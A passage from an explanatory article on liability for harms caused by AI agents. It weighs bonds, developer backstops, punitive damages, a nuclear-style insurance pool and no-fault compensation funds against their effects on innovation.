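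A bond is simpler because nobody has to assess how careful the deployer is. The deployer deposits money and loses it if its agent does harm. In the example, a $3.5 million bond would be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But if the firm pays 5 percent interest to borrow that sum, the bond costs $175,000 a year, more than the agent earns. Bonds make sense mainly for large operations, such as an agent that controls hundreds of rented computers.

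The remaining option is a backstop, under which the developer pays whatever damages the deployer can't. This gives the developer a reason to check its customers, require them to carry insurance and cut off dangerous agents quickly. It also suits cases where the developer's choices caused much of the risk. The drawback is that deployers might deliberately keep few assets, since the developer would pay the rest. A deployer that chose dangerous settings should still lose everything it put into the business before the developer pays.

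A backstop is also limited because an AI agent could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Weil has proposed elsewhere that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while they were still solvent. Juries would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and they might do it badly, but the alternative is to wait for a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

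The United States has a more established system for paying for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site must carry insurance, now about $500 million, and after a serious accident all the reactor owners contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps what they owe. The pool gives owners a reason to watch each other's safety, since they would all pay for one company's mistake. A few leading AI developers could probably run a similar system.

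### Would liability slow useful work?

Several Republicans at the September hearing worried more about falling behind China than about rogue agents. Senator Joni Ernst accepted that people have fears about AI but insisted that the United States must keep innovating.

Strict liability rightly stops some work, such as that of the agent that earned $150,000 a year but caused $200,000 in harm. But suppose the same agent also finds flaws in free software, which saves strangers $200,000 a year and earns the firm nothing. Society would then gain $150,000 a year after counting the harm, yet the firm would still lose $50,000 under strict liability and switch the agent off. Work that mostly benefits other people needs either a softer liability rule or a subsidy.

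Evidence from medicine on how liability affects innovation is mixed. In the early 1990s, patients sued American companies that had supplied plastics for medical implants that failed. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents on new implants then fell sharply compared with patents on other devices. The plastics were a tiny part of the suppliers' business and weren't worth the legal risk. An AI developer might likewise refuse to serve hospitals if each one brought in little revenue but could expose the developer to a large lawsuit.

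But Galasso and Luo also found that when American states limited damages for medical malpractice, companies patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who faced less liability apparently had less reason to buy devices that made treatment safer. Liability for AI agents could similarly create customers for better monitoring and containment, which few deployers have much reason to buy now.

Governments can also compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares three approaches: assigning blame, shielding companies from lawsuits if they follow agreed standards, and no-fault compensation. According to ARI, the report's main author, Iskandar Haykel, wants to combine them. For example, a company could earn protection from punitive damages by passing outside safety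 tests, while victims with small losses could claim from a fund.

Vaccines show how such a fund can keep a useful product on the market. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the business, and in 1986 Congress created a no-fault programme that now collects 75 cents for each disease a vaccine dose prevents. Every manufacturer pays the same rate, so the charge gives none of them a reason to be more careful. This is acceptable for vaccines because regulators test them thoroughly before sale. Nobody tests AI agents as thoroughly, so a fund for their victims should charge more to developers and deployers with worse safety records.
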